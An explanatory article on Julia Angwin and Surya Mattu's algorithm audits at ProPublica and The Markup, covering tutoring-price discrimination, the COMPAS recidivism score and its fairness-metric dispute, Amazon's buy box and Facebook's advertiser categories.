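# Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu's joint work in algorithmic accountability journalism

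## The two journalists and their method

Julia Angwin is an American investigative reporter and editor, and Surya Mattu is an engineer who became a data journalist. They worked together from 2015 at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom in New York, and later at The Markup, a newsroom Angwin co-founded in 2018 to report on how technology affects society. With colleagues, they tested software that scores criminal defendants, ranks sellers, prices car insurance and selects what people see online. This work is called algorithmic accountability journalism, in which reporters examine how automated systems treat people and whether the systems' owners describe that treatment accurately.

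Their main tool was the algorithm audit, a test that compares an automated system's inputs, outputs and real-world outcomes, usually without access to its code. Most of the systems they studied were black boxes, meaning outsiders could observe the inputs and outputs but not the rules connecting them. They also published the method, data, limitations and often the code behind their stories so that others could check their work, a practice The Markup calls "Show Your Work".

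### Careers and joint work

Angwin reported for The Wall Street Journal from 2000 to 2013 and led its privacy investigations team. The team's series "What They Know" began in July 2010, and engineers worked on it from the start. The technologist Ashkan Soltani recalls in *Wall Street Journal’s “What They Know” Series* that Angwin approached him after his earlier research on online tracking, and that he built software to crawl websites and record their tracking technology. In *Sites Feed Personal Details To New Tracking Industry*, Angwin and McGinty (2010) reported that the 50 largest US sites installed an average of 64 tracking files on a visitor's computer. The Pulitzer Prizes list the Journal's staff as 2012 finalists in Explanatory Reporting for the privacy coverage (Angwin's biographies give the year as 2011).

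Angwin moved to ProPublica in 2013. Programmers were scarce in both newsrooms, she explained in *Julia Angwin on The Markup's Groundbreaking Data Journalism*, an early 2021 interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet. A big newsroom might have ten data reporters for hundreds of colleagues, so she often hired contract programmers.

Mattu had worked as an engineer at Bell Labs and held a fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, when he began publishing with ProPublica. He was a contributing researcher there, then the data reporter on Gizmodo's Special Projects Desk, and after that a data engineer and journalist at The Markup, according to The Markup's *Surya Mattu*, his staff profile. The list of publications in Data & Society's *Surya Mattu* gives the dates of the ProPublica work. It includes an October 2015 story on Uber's surge pricing that Mattu wrote with the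 reporter Lauren Kirchner and without Angwin. The joint work falls into these years:

- **September 2015:** prices of an online tutoring course, with Jeff Larson, ProPublica's data editor.
- **May 2016:** COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, with Larson and Kirchner.
- **September 2016:** Amazon's choice of sellers and, with the engagement editor Terry Parris Jr., what Facebook knows about its users.
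- **October 2016:** how software picks up bias from its training data, with Parris and Seongtaek Lim.
- **April 2017:** car insurance premiums, with Larson and Kirchner.
- **Until August 2022:** The Markup, which Mattu left that month and Angwin in February 2023.

The ProPublica stories were finalists in two 2017 competitions but won neither. The Pulitzer Prizes list Angwin, Larson, Mattu, Kirchner and Parris as finalists in Explanatory Reporting. The citation commends the team for making "tangible the abstract world of algorithms" through clear prose and data analysis, and it mentions criminal justice, online shopping and social media. The Panama Papers won the prize. ProPublica identifies the nominated series as "Machine Bias". *Breaking the Black Box* (2017), the Online Journalism Awards entry for a related set of explainers, lists the same five people as finalists in Topical Reporting,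 Medium Newsroom.

### A first audit: the price of a tutoring course

The 2015 tutoring story shows, on a small scale, how an audit works from start to finish. The Princeton Review, which prepares students for the SAT college admissions test, asked website visitors for a ZIP code before quoting a price. Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate looking for price discrimination for a class project, noticed that the price changed with the ZIP code. A fellow student posted the software they had used to collect prices.

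In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* (2015), Larson, Mattu and Angwin report that they then improved the students' scraper, software that automatically collects data from web pages, and used it to download a price for every US ZIP code in July and August 2015. The most expensive package cost between $6,600 and $8,400, depending on the ZIP code. They matched prices to census data on race, income and education, dropping 6,252 of 33,144 census areas because data were missing or the sampling error was too large. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant, linked prices to income and the Asian share of the population.

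They then divided the share of Asian residents who lived in higher-priced areas by the share of all other residents who did, and got a ratio of 1.8. To check whether this was because Asians lived in richer places, the team repeated the calculation separately for areas below and above the national median income. The ratio was 2.2 in the poorer areas and 1.4 in the richer ones, so income alone did not explain the gap. Leaving out New York City, where everyone saw the top price, did not change the result much.

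The company replied that its prices followed local costs and competition and that any difference between groups was incidental. The team did not allege that the difference was intentional. Its data showed what price a person in each place would see, but not who bought the course. ProPublica credited the students in its news story, and the team deposited its data in a public archive so others could repeat the analysis.

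### Where the data come from

Researchers define an audit in slightly different ways. Metaxa and colleagues (2021), quoted in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), define it as systematically and repeatedly querying an algorithm and drawing inferences from its outputs. That fits the investigation of tutoring prices but fits the COMPAS audit less well, because the reporters sent no queries and worked from scores that a county had already given to real defendants. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 academic audits, defines an audit more broadly as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially harmful behavior. This definition covers both investigations.

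Public records are one source of data. For the COMPAS work, Angwin's team requested two years of scores under Florida's public records law and had to hire a lawyer to get them, as she recounted in *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account* (2018). Such requests work only if a government holds the records. Scraping doesn't require anyone's cooperation and was the most common method in Bandy's review, used in 30 of the 62 studies.

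Auditors can test a website that personalizes its output by sending it simulated users, also called sock puppets. In December 2012 The Wall Street Journal tested online shops by routing visits through computers in different places and building artificial browsing histories. It found that the distance to a rival's store accounted for about 90 percent of the price pattern at the office supplier Staples. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents as the simulated users, with personas fixed beforehand from survey data, though invented users may still behave differently from real ones.

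A data panel, a group of volunteers or paid participants who share what a platform shows them, avoids that problem, but its results depend on who joins. At ProPublica, Angwin had worked on a tool that collected political advertisements from the Facebook feeds of volunteer readers. Those readers were mostly liberal, she told Reimagining the Internet, so it collected mostly liberal advertisements. The Markup later paid its panelists for this reason, but still had more Biden voters than Trump voters. Panels have become more important as platforms raise the price of data access and ban researchers' accounts, a trend that *FairFare* (2025) describes.

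Auditors rarely read the code. Bandy counted four code audits, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the vast majority of empirical work still infers a system's behavior from its outputs. Angwin defended that approach in 2018, arguing that algorithms are often hard to understand even when visible and that companies have no incentive to open them. She concluded that reporters should audit the algorithms' decisions instead.

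Journalists who work from a system's outputs can't be certain what caused them. ProPublica had learned this in 2012 with Message Machine, a project that gathered thousands of emails from Barack Obama's presidential campaign, along with survey answers from recipients. The reporters wrote that one set of emails targeted people by age. After the election they found that the campaign had instead used donation history, which correlated with age. Nicholas Diakopoulos, then a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tells the story in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) as a warning about inferring a system's inputs from correlations.

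### Who came before

Angwin's biography on the *Team* page of Proof News, the newsroom she started after The Markup, says she "forged a new field of algorithmic accountability" at ProPublica. That somewhat overstates her role, because Diakopoulos finished his report in December 2013, well before the tutoring story. In it he already used the term, explained how to study a black box by varying its inputs and watching its outputs, and presented five cases by journalists, including Message Machine and the Journal's price tests. He also linked the approach to the scientific method and urged reporters to write up their methods so that others could repeat them.

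Academics were also studying platforms. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues set out the main research designs for auditing them, and researchers at Northeastern University reported that large shopping and travel sites steered some users toward more expensive products. Other journalists published their code too. In January 2016, four months before the COMPAS story, BuzzFeed News released code and anonymized data with an investigation of match-fixing in tennis, as Columbia Journalism Review (2016) noted.

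Some of the earlier work was Angwin's own, since her Journal team had employed engineers to measure tracking from 2010. The ProPublica series did become a reference point. In *The Algorithms Beat*, a later handbook chapter, Diakopoulos starts with "Machine Bias" when he describes how a beat on algorithms was forming. The same Proof News biography also makes a more modest and better-supported claim, that Angwin "codified" the publication of methods, code and data at The Markup.

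### From hunch to publication

Angwin described the method in February 2023 in a farewell letter to readers of The Markup, as part of ten lessons from her time there. It starts with choosing a subject. Before taking on a project, reporters at The Markup filled in a checklist whose first item was scale, meaning how many people a problem affected. Novelty came lower on the list, so a practice people had already half noticed could be worth months of measurement if it affected nearly everyone.

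The reporter then turns a tip or hunch into a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Angwin's example of a bad hypothesis is that Facebook is irredeemably bad, which she calls a hot take. A good one is that Facebook broke its promise to stop recommending political groups during a US presidential election. She warns against opening a dataset and looking for a story in it. Reaching a usable hypothesis can be slow. Her team spent six months reporting on criminal risk scores before it collected any data.

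The next step is to get the data, which the newsroom often has to collect itself. Angwin gives a political reason for this, which is that institutions rich enough to build large datasets seldom want to gather information that others could use against them. The sample size should suit the claim, and she points out that a single secret court document was enough to prove that US intelligence agencies were collecting Americans' call logs.

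Before publication, statisticians and specialists in the field check the analysis. They see the methodology but never the article, because showing a draft story to outsiders would be a firing offense in most newsrooms. The subject of the investigation then receives the data, code and analysis so that it can look for errors. Angwin calls this adversarial review and argues that nobody has a stronger motive to find a mistake. The subject does have that motive, but the reporter learns only what it is willing to disclose. In 2012, for example, nobody inside the Obama campaign would talk to ProPublica, and the error about age went uncorrected until after the election.

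Finally, the newsroom publishes the dataset, the code and a long account of the method and its limitations. Angwin says that this builds trust, and that over time these accounts often get more web traffic than the stories they support.

### Limitations in place of objectivity

In *A Letter From Our Founder* (2024), Angwin offers the method as a replacement for objectivity. She argues that vague ideals such as "objectivity" and "fairness" can lead journalists to treat unequal claims as equal, and that it is better for them to say what they know and what they don't. Her example is Emmanuel Martinez, a Markup reporter who investigated bias in mortgage approvals without applicants' credit scores, which the government does not release. He listed the missing scores among the limitations, so readers of his methodology know which fact might overturn the finding. Readers have no such way to check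 a reporter's assurance of being objective. Angwin traces the idea to the journalist Walter Lippmann, whose call for scientific habits in reporting she dates to 1922.

The argument is convincing for missing facts but harder to apply to choices, because someone has to decide which harm deserves a hypothesis and then which number would count as unfair. Bandy warns that auditors can almost always find some metric that suggests discrimination, and that companies can just as easily find one that suggests equal treatment. He compares the danger to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one with a striking result. He also wants every audit to answer the question "compared to what?" convincingly.

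In their study of the Princeton Review's tutoring prices, Larson, Mattu and Angwin compared groups of people by where they lived and found a ratio of 1.8. The Princeton Review wanted a comparison with the local price of tutors, which might have shrunk the gap or eliminated it. The team had no data on tutors' pay, which is an ordinary limitation. But more data would not settle the moral and legal question of whether a price gap matters when it falls on one ethnic group without anyone intending it. ProPublica noted that unintentional discrimination can be illegal under US law in housing and employment, but the same doctrine did not apply to online prices.

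More recent work on auditing tries to constrain these choices. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) has the auditor select a fairness criterion and fix every other design decision before looking at the data. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that the metric must be justified separately for each application. Angwin's rule of starting with a hypothesis offers some of the same protection, because it discourages searching the data for a dramatic number. But she does not ask reporters to commit publicly to a measure in advance, so readers have to trust that the newsroom chose it before seeing the results. In Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin’s attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024), she calls the scientific method "more of a philosophical approach" and says that journalism moves too fast for formal peer review and ethics boards.

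So choosing a measure of fairness still requires judgement, and readers will not see that judgement in a list of limitations unless the reporter also explains the choice. Open data is the better safeguard because critics who prefer a different measure can calculate it. Angwin seemed to welcome debate over the choice in 2018, when she said of criminal risk scores that there was now a chance to "examine what we considered fair". By then the maker of COMPAS had reanalyzed ProPublica's data using its own preferred measure and reached the opposite conclusion.

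## The audit of the COMPAS risk score

In 2014, Angwin learned from a short paper by researchers at Data & Society that US courts used software to predict which defendants would commit more crimes. She recalled in The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) that this sounded like science fiction to her and that, as a technology reporter, she doubted such software was ready for use. She decided to test one widely used score. On May 23, 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

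COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now called Equivant, derives the score from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. None of the questions is about race, but they do cover whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends use illegal drugs. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The company does not disclose how it calculates the score.

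The team tested the accuracy of the scores in Broward County, Florida, but not how judges used them. The sheriff's office there had adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, because it wanted to relieve crowded jails without building another one. Broward did not use the scores in sentencing. The story's clearest example of a score changing a punishment came instead from Wisconsin, where a judge saw a man's high score for violence, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

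### Building the data

Angwin's team obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. To find out what these people did next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and added jail and prison records. They matched records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records led to some wrong matches, so the team checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75 percent.

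The team defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years for a crime committed after the one that led to the score. The two-year window came from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The team left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

The news story lists its authors as Angwin, Larson, Mattu and Kirchner. ProPublica's separate account of the method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, lists Larson and Mattu first and Angwin last. That order suggests that Larson and Mattu did much of the analysis, but neither piece credits anyone with a particular task.

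### Three ways to count mistakes

For its main test the team treated medium and high scores as one group, "higher risk", and compared that label with what happened to 7,214 people. The dispute that followed turns on three measures:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of people labelled higher risk among those who did not reoffend.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of people labelled low risk among those who did reoffend.
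- The **positive predictive value** is the share of people who reoffended among those labelled higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
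| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |

"Machine Bias" centres on two racial gaps in COMPAS's errors. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had put 805, or about 45 percent, in the higher-risk group. For white defendants it was 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, labelling nearly half of the white reoffenders low risk.

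The story also called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", because 61 percent of all the people labelled higher risk were arrested again. That comparison understates COMPAS's performance. If the labels had been assigned by coin flip, about 45 percent of the people labelled higher risk would have been arrested again, the same rate as in the whole group. Only 20 percent of the people flagged by the separate score for violence were arrested for a violent crime, but that was also higher than the overall rate of about 11 percent.

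### The "45 percent more likely" finding

The team also tested whether defendants with similar records got different scores, which error rates can't show. As in the tutoring story, they ran a logistic regression, this time on 6,172 defendants. The factors were race, age, sex, earlier offenses, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. "Machine Bias" reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a medium or high score.

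*Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, teaching material from D-Lab, a data science center at the University of California, Berkeley, reruns the model and shows how to get the 45 percent figure. A logistic regression yields odds, and converting them to "more likely" requires a starting probability. The 45 percent figure uses the model's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offenses and a felony charge who did not reoffend. The model gives him about an 18 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. For a man under 25 who did reoffend but is otherwise the same, the chances are 61 and 72 percent, a relative difference of less than 20 percent. The model finds a racial gap in every case, but the story applied the baseline case's "45 percent more likely" to all defendants.

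### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe saw the results before publication and rejected them in a letter. Later in 2016 three of its researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, published a longer rebuttal using ProPublica's data. They looked at how often defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend. On ProPublica's figures, this was true of 37 percent of the Black defendants with that label and 41 percent of the white ones. A judge could therefore read the label in about the same way for either group, and Northpointe argued that this is what fairness requires of a risk score.

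Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stake in COMPAS, reached a similar view that September in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the standards that psychologists use to check educational tests for bias, under which a given score should predict the same outcome for each group. They found no significant racial difference in how scores related to new arrests. Among defendants with low scores, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for high scores.

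### Why both sets of figures can be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were using the same table, and neither had its arithmetic wrong. A formula links the three error measures to p, the share of a group that reoffends:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. Multiplying by the share of reoffenders whom the score flags gives the number of correct flags per non-reoffender. The last factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. The product is the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

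For Black defendants in Broward this comes to 1.059 × 0.720 × 0.588, or about 45 percent. If COMPAS had had the same false negative rate and positive predictive value for white defendants, only the first factor would have changed, to 0.649, because a smaller share of them reoffended. Their false positive rate would then have been about 27 percent. So even a score that Northpointe could call perfectly even-handed would have left a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

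The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result the same year for scores with many levels. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both.

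ProPublica treated the proofs as support for its findings. In *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, Angwin and Larson wrote that the bias they had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". They were partly right. The gap was largely inevitable once the designers chose to make scores mean the same thing for everyone, but whether it counts as bias is the point in dispute. Critics can use the same proofs to argue that ProPublica blamed COMPAS for a difference in arrest rates.

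Angwin did not change her view. In 2021 she wrote in The Markup that when the scores were wrong, they were twice as likely to wrongly predict an arrest for Black defendants. This was a slip, because the factor of two holds among people who did not reoffend. Wrongly predicted arrests made up 60 percent of the score's mistakes for Black defendants and 43 percent for white defendants.

The positive predictive value is the right measure for a judge, who has the score and wants to know what it implies. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who would never have reoffended, because it is the chance of being flagged anyway. In Broward that chance was much higher for Black people. A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with identical scores differently because of their race.

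The data record arrests rather than crimes, a problem that no choice of measure solves. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap between 51 and 39 percent partly reflects policing. COMPAS could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. ProPublica raised this possibility only indirectly, by quoting Canadian researchers on another risk score. Flores and colleagues also accepted that policing might be biased, but argued that an objective score could still reduce the bias already in the system.

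### What critics found in the published data

ProPublica put the scores, criminal histories and code online in a repository titled *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. That made the reanalysis by Flores and colleagues possible, and some of their objections hold up. ProPublica had based its conclusion that COMPAS performed differently by race partly on a result that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0578) in a sample of more than 10,000 people. Flores and colleagues rightly called this careless.

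Some of their other objections are weaker. They complained that testing the reoffending scores on pretrial defendants was invalid because Northpointe had designed the scores for people on probation or parole. But Broward was giving those scores to judges in pretrial hearings, and an audit should test a tool as people actually use it. They also objected to combining medium and high scores. When they counted only high scores as risky, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. ProPublica had reported the same threefold difference in its own method paper.

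A more serious mistake went unnoticed for three years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found it by plotting the dates on which people had received their scores. ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014, for a full two years. It correctly dropped the people in this group who had not reoffended, but it kept the 998 who had. The dataset therefore contained 44 percent more reoffenders than it should have.

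Removing the 998 defendants lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The positive predictive value, the share of defendants labelled higher risk who were arrested again, drops from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they involve only people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates hardly change. ProPublica's central finding still holds. Its most affected figure is the 61 percent, which falls to 52. Northpointe, and Flores and colleagues, had both used the data without noticing the flaw.

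Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, asked whether race was needed to explain the gaps. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, and younger people get arrested more often. The researchers tried a rule that predicts a new arrest only for people aged 24 or under. It also produced more false positives among Black defendants and more false negatives among white ones. Their abstract calls the rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, but that overstates the result, since the gaps were about 10 points, roughly half those for COMPAS. Citing previous work, they add that a model that also counts earlier offenses does match COMPAS.

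Rudin and colleagues also dismissed ProPublica's regression because, they said, it assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score when the real relationship is curved. The published model makes no such assumption, since it sorts people into three age bands. But a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same band, so some of the effect of age could still show up as an effect of race. When Rudin's team removed their own estimate of the age effect, adding race barely improved their predictions of the remaining score. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly once age and criminal history are known, but acknowledged that nobody outside the company can verify this. Their main objection was to the secrecy. They found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score, and could not tell whether a typing error or the formula was responsible.

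These critics all compared Black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined Hispanic defendants, whom most of the debate had ignored. Rodà's *The COMPAS case*, a 2025 paper on teaching the dispute to computer science students, criticizes both sides and then sorts the data by sex. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 52 percent of the women reoffended, compared with 65 percent of the men. COMPAS was therefore too harsh on women by the standard that Northpointe used to defend itself on race. Rodà is surprised that the public debate missed this. ProPublica had reported a similar gap in 2016, and had noted that Northpointe sold a separate test for women that Broward did not use, but it left this out of the main story.

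### Effects on research and in court

The investigation had a more visible effect on research than on the courts. In 2019 Barenstein described the Broward data as perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define and measure discrimination by software. Researchers used it to test many definitions of fairness, mostly without checking how ProPublica had assembled it.

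Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who helped write a textbook on the subject, now thinks that much of this effort was misdirected. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would still need a justification, and defendants would still struggle to challenge a score they can't inspect. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool can pick out people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, most detention based on these scores is unjustified, and the argument over false positive rates was about how to distribute that harm.

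This criticism applies better to the academic debate than to "Machine Bias", which described secret formulas, defendants who could rarely contest their scores and a judge who abandoned a plea deal. But the story's subheading said that the software was "biased against blacks", and people argued about that claim. Narayanan grants that the claim affected the public in a way that complaints about procedure seldom do. He also points to Kentucky, where risk scores ended up helping white defendants more than Black ones. A test of the scores alone would miss this disparity, which arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges elsewhere.

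Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had challenged the use of COMPAS at his sentencing before the story appeared. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. Rodà recounts that the court let judges keep considering the scores but required that they be warned of the tool's limits, including possible racial and gender bias. In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) described the fairness proofs as "new research to support a racial bias challenge to COMPAS". Four years later Angwin wrote that risk scores remained popular in criminal justice despite their known flaws.

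In Broward, the scores may have mattered less than the story implied. John Hurley, the judge who handled most pretrial release hearings there, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The team found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but acknowledged that this could be because poorer defendants have more trouble paying bond. The sheriff's office promised to study the findings. It is unclear whether the county still uses COMPAS. The National Center for State Courts' *About Risk Assessment* lists New York as the place where the tool is used and does not mention Broward in that entry, but the list is undated and could easily omit a single county.

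## The audits of Amazon, Facebook and car insurers

In September 2016, four months after the COMPAS story, Angwin and Mattu published an audit of the software Amazon uses to choose among competing sellers. Data & Society's *Julia Angwin*, a list of her publications, credits the audit to the two of them alone, though Kirchner and Larson contributed research.

When several merchants sell the same product on Amazon, the company picks one offer to show by default in the "buy box", beside the "add to cart" button. Most shoppers never see the other offers, which appear on a separate page that Amazon said it sorted by price plus shipping.

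### Testing the buy box

Angwin and Mattu scraped data again, as in the tutoring study. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Shopping Algorithm*, their software posed as a Brooklyn shopper without Prime, Amazon's $99-a-year membership with free shipping. It collected 6,973 offers for 250 bestselling products over several weeks. Some offers showed no shipping price. All of these came from Amazon itself or from merchants in its "Fulfilled by Amazon" program, who pay the company to store and ship their goods. The software put these items in the cart and went to checkout to find the shipping cost. The reporters added shipping to every price and ranked the offers again.

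Their main example was a vial of Loctite super glue. Amazon gave the buy box to its own offer at $7.80, but shipping raised the price to $14.31. A Texas retailer with good customer ratings was selling the same glue for $6.75 with free shipping. Amazon's offer ranked fifth on the comparison page and would have ranked 39th if the ranking had included shipping.

ProPublica reported that Amazon and the merchants who paid for its services got the buy box about three-quarters of the time, even when other sellers were substantially cheaper. They also made up 94 percent of the winners that did not have the cheapest offer. The story does not give their share of all offers, which readers would need to judge how lopsided that is.

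The evidence about the comparison page is stronger. Leaving out shipping moved Amazon-linked offers up the list in more than 80 percent of cases. From February 2013 to December 2015, Amazon advertised this advantage on its website, telling merchants that they would "get an edge" from the program because most of its listings were ranked without a shipping cost.

The missing shipping costs don't explain every result. Beauty Bridge, a small New Jersey retailer, offered a self-tanning lotion for $27.03 with free shipping. Amazon charged $29.98, or $35.46 with shipping, yet it had both the buy box and the top place on the comparison page. Beauty Bridge had its own warehouse but had joined the fulfillment program in 2014, after its sales fell 30 percent from their peak. Its owners said sales then recovered, but the program's fees kept profits from recovering too.

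Two of the story's figures are hard to reconcile. Angwin and Mattu put the average gap between the buy box price and the cheapest price at $7.88 "for the 250 products", which would add up to $1,970, but they wrote that someone who bought the whole list from the buy box would pay about $1,400 extra. The figures would fit if the average covered only about 178 products, perhaps those where the buy box was not the cheapest offer, but ProPublica did not explain the difference. The gap also probably includes shipping. If so, this customer would pay the extra only by ordering the products separately, because Amazon shipped orders of $49 or more in eligible items for free.

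### Amazon's reply and later evidence

Amazon responded a few hours after publication that nine out of ten items ordered could ship free, either through Prime or in orders above $49, and that it had designed its sorting for those orders. ProPublica's story had already acknowledged that the rankings were correct for such customers. In *Amazon Defends Its Pricing Algorithm But Distorts Shipping Details*, a ProPublica follow-up to which Angwin contributed, Umansky argued that the remaining tenth probably meant billions of dollars in sales. That estimate may be high, because it treats a tenth of items as a tenth of revenue, and orders that incur shipping charges tend to be small. Umansky's better point was that Amazon promised on its own website to rank offers by price plus shipping, to which a spokesman replied that there was "no disparity".

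The news site GeekWire tried the test on a wool blanket. Amazon's offer was listed first at $15.56 but cost $23.17 at checkout, while the offer below it stayed at $17.99.

An earlier academic study seems at first to contradict ProPublica. For *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson of Northeastern University followed 1,000 bestselling products for six weeks in 2015. They trained a model to predict the buy box winner from seven facts about each seller, and it was right at least 75 percent of the time. Two measures of how close a seller was to the lowest price accounted for 69 percent of the weight in the model. Whether the seller was Amazon accounted for 10 percent, and whether the seller used Amazon's fulfillment program for only 2 percent.

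The two teams measured price differently, though. The Northeastern researchers took prices and shipping costs from the comparison page without going to checkout, so a merchant in the fulfillment program could look cheapest in their data but expensive in ProPublica's. They also cautioned that Amazon's advantage did not prove favoritism, since Amazon might do well on factors they could not observe, such as sales volume. The same caution applies to ProPublica's buy box finding.

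Other reporters at The Markup returned to the subject in October 2021 with *When Amazon Takes the Buy Box, It Doesn't Give It Up*. They reported that Amazon had given itself the buy box for about 40 percent of popular products, while no other seller had it for more than about half a percent. Twelve weeks later Amazon still held 98 percent of the buy boxes it had won on products that others also sold. About nine in ten winning sellers used Amazon's shipping service.

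The reporters also concluded that the buy box had become more stable. The winner changed for fewer than three in ten of their products, compared with seven in ten in the Northeastern study. Part of this difference may come from how often each team checked. The Northeastern team checked every 25 minutes, whereas The Markup compared two snapshots and would have missed any seller who lost the buy box and regained it in between.

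By then regulators were examining the buy box too. In November 2020 the European Commission had opened an investigation into whether Amazon favored its own offers and those of merchants using its shipping. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., had sued Amazon in May 2021. The Markup did not link either case to the 2016 story. Amazon told Congress that it did not favor itself, but acknowledged that fast, free delivery to Prime members was a factor in choosing which offer won the buy box.

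### Breaking the Black Box

In autumn 2016, ProPublica published four short explainers under the title "Breaking the Black Box". Data & Society credits the first to Angwin, Parris and Mattu, and the third to those three and Seongtaek Lim.

The series began on September 28 with ProPublica's *What Facebook Knows About You* and a Chrome extension for readers. Facebook already listed the interests it had assigned to each user, but on a page deep in its settings. The extension displayed this list and let people mark each entry as "wrong", "creepy" or "spot on". They could then send the list to ProPublica, which promised not to collect identifying details.

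Readers sent in more than 52,000 different categories, including "Pretending to Text in Awkward Situations". The reporters compared these with a list of 29,000 categories that Facebook offered to advertisers. Nearly 600 of the advertisers' categories came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people's offline lives, and most of those concerned money, such as household income or liquid assets. Angwin, Parris and Mattu reported that December, in *Facebook Isn’t Telling You How Much It Really Knows About You*, that none of the brokers' information appeared in what Facebook showed its users. Readers who install such a tool are not typical Facebook users, so their votes on what was creepy mean little. This matters less for the main finding, because a whole class of data was missing from tens of thousands of entries.

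Facebook said it treated this data differently because brokers sold it widely and Facebook had not collected it. Users who objected could contact the brokers. One broker, Datalogix, required a request by post with a copy of government identification. Facebook also said that people could click on an advertisement to learn whether it used brokers' data, though not which facts about them. ProPublica added this to its version of the story in a clarification in January 2017.

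The readers' data also led ProPublica to discover that advertisers could exclude people by race, according to the team's Online Journalism Awards entry. ProPublica bought an advertisement in Facebook's housing categories that excluded African Americans, Hispanics and Asian Americans. Angwin wrote that story with Terry Parris. Mattu has no byline on it, so his connection is through the browser tool. Facebook at first defended the option, then said in November 2016 that it would build an automated system to help it spot illegally discriminatory advertisements. The browser tool could show how Facebook categorized people but not what it put in their feeds, which The Markup later studied with Citizen Browser.

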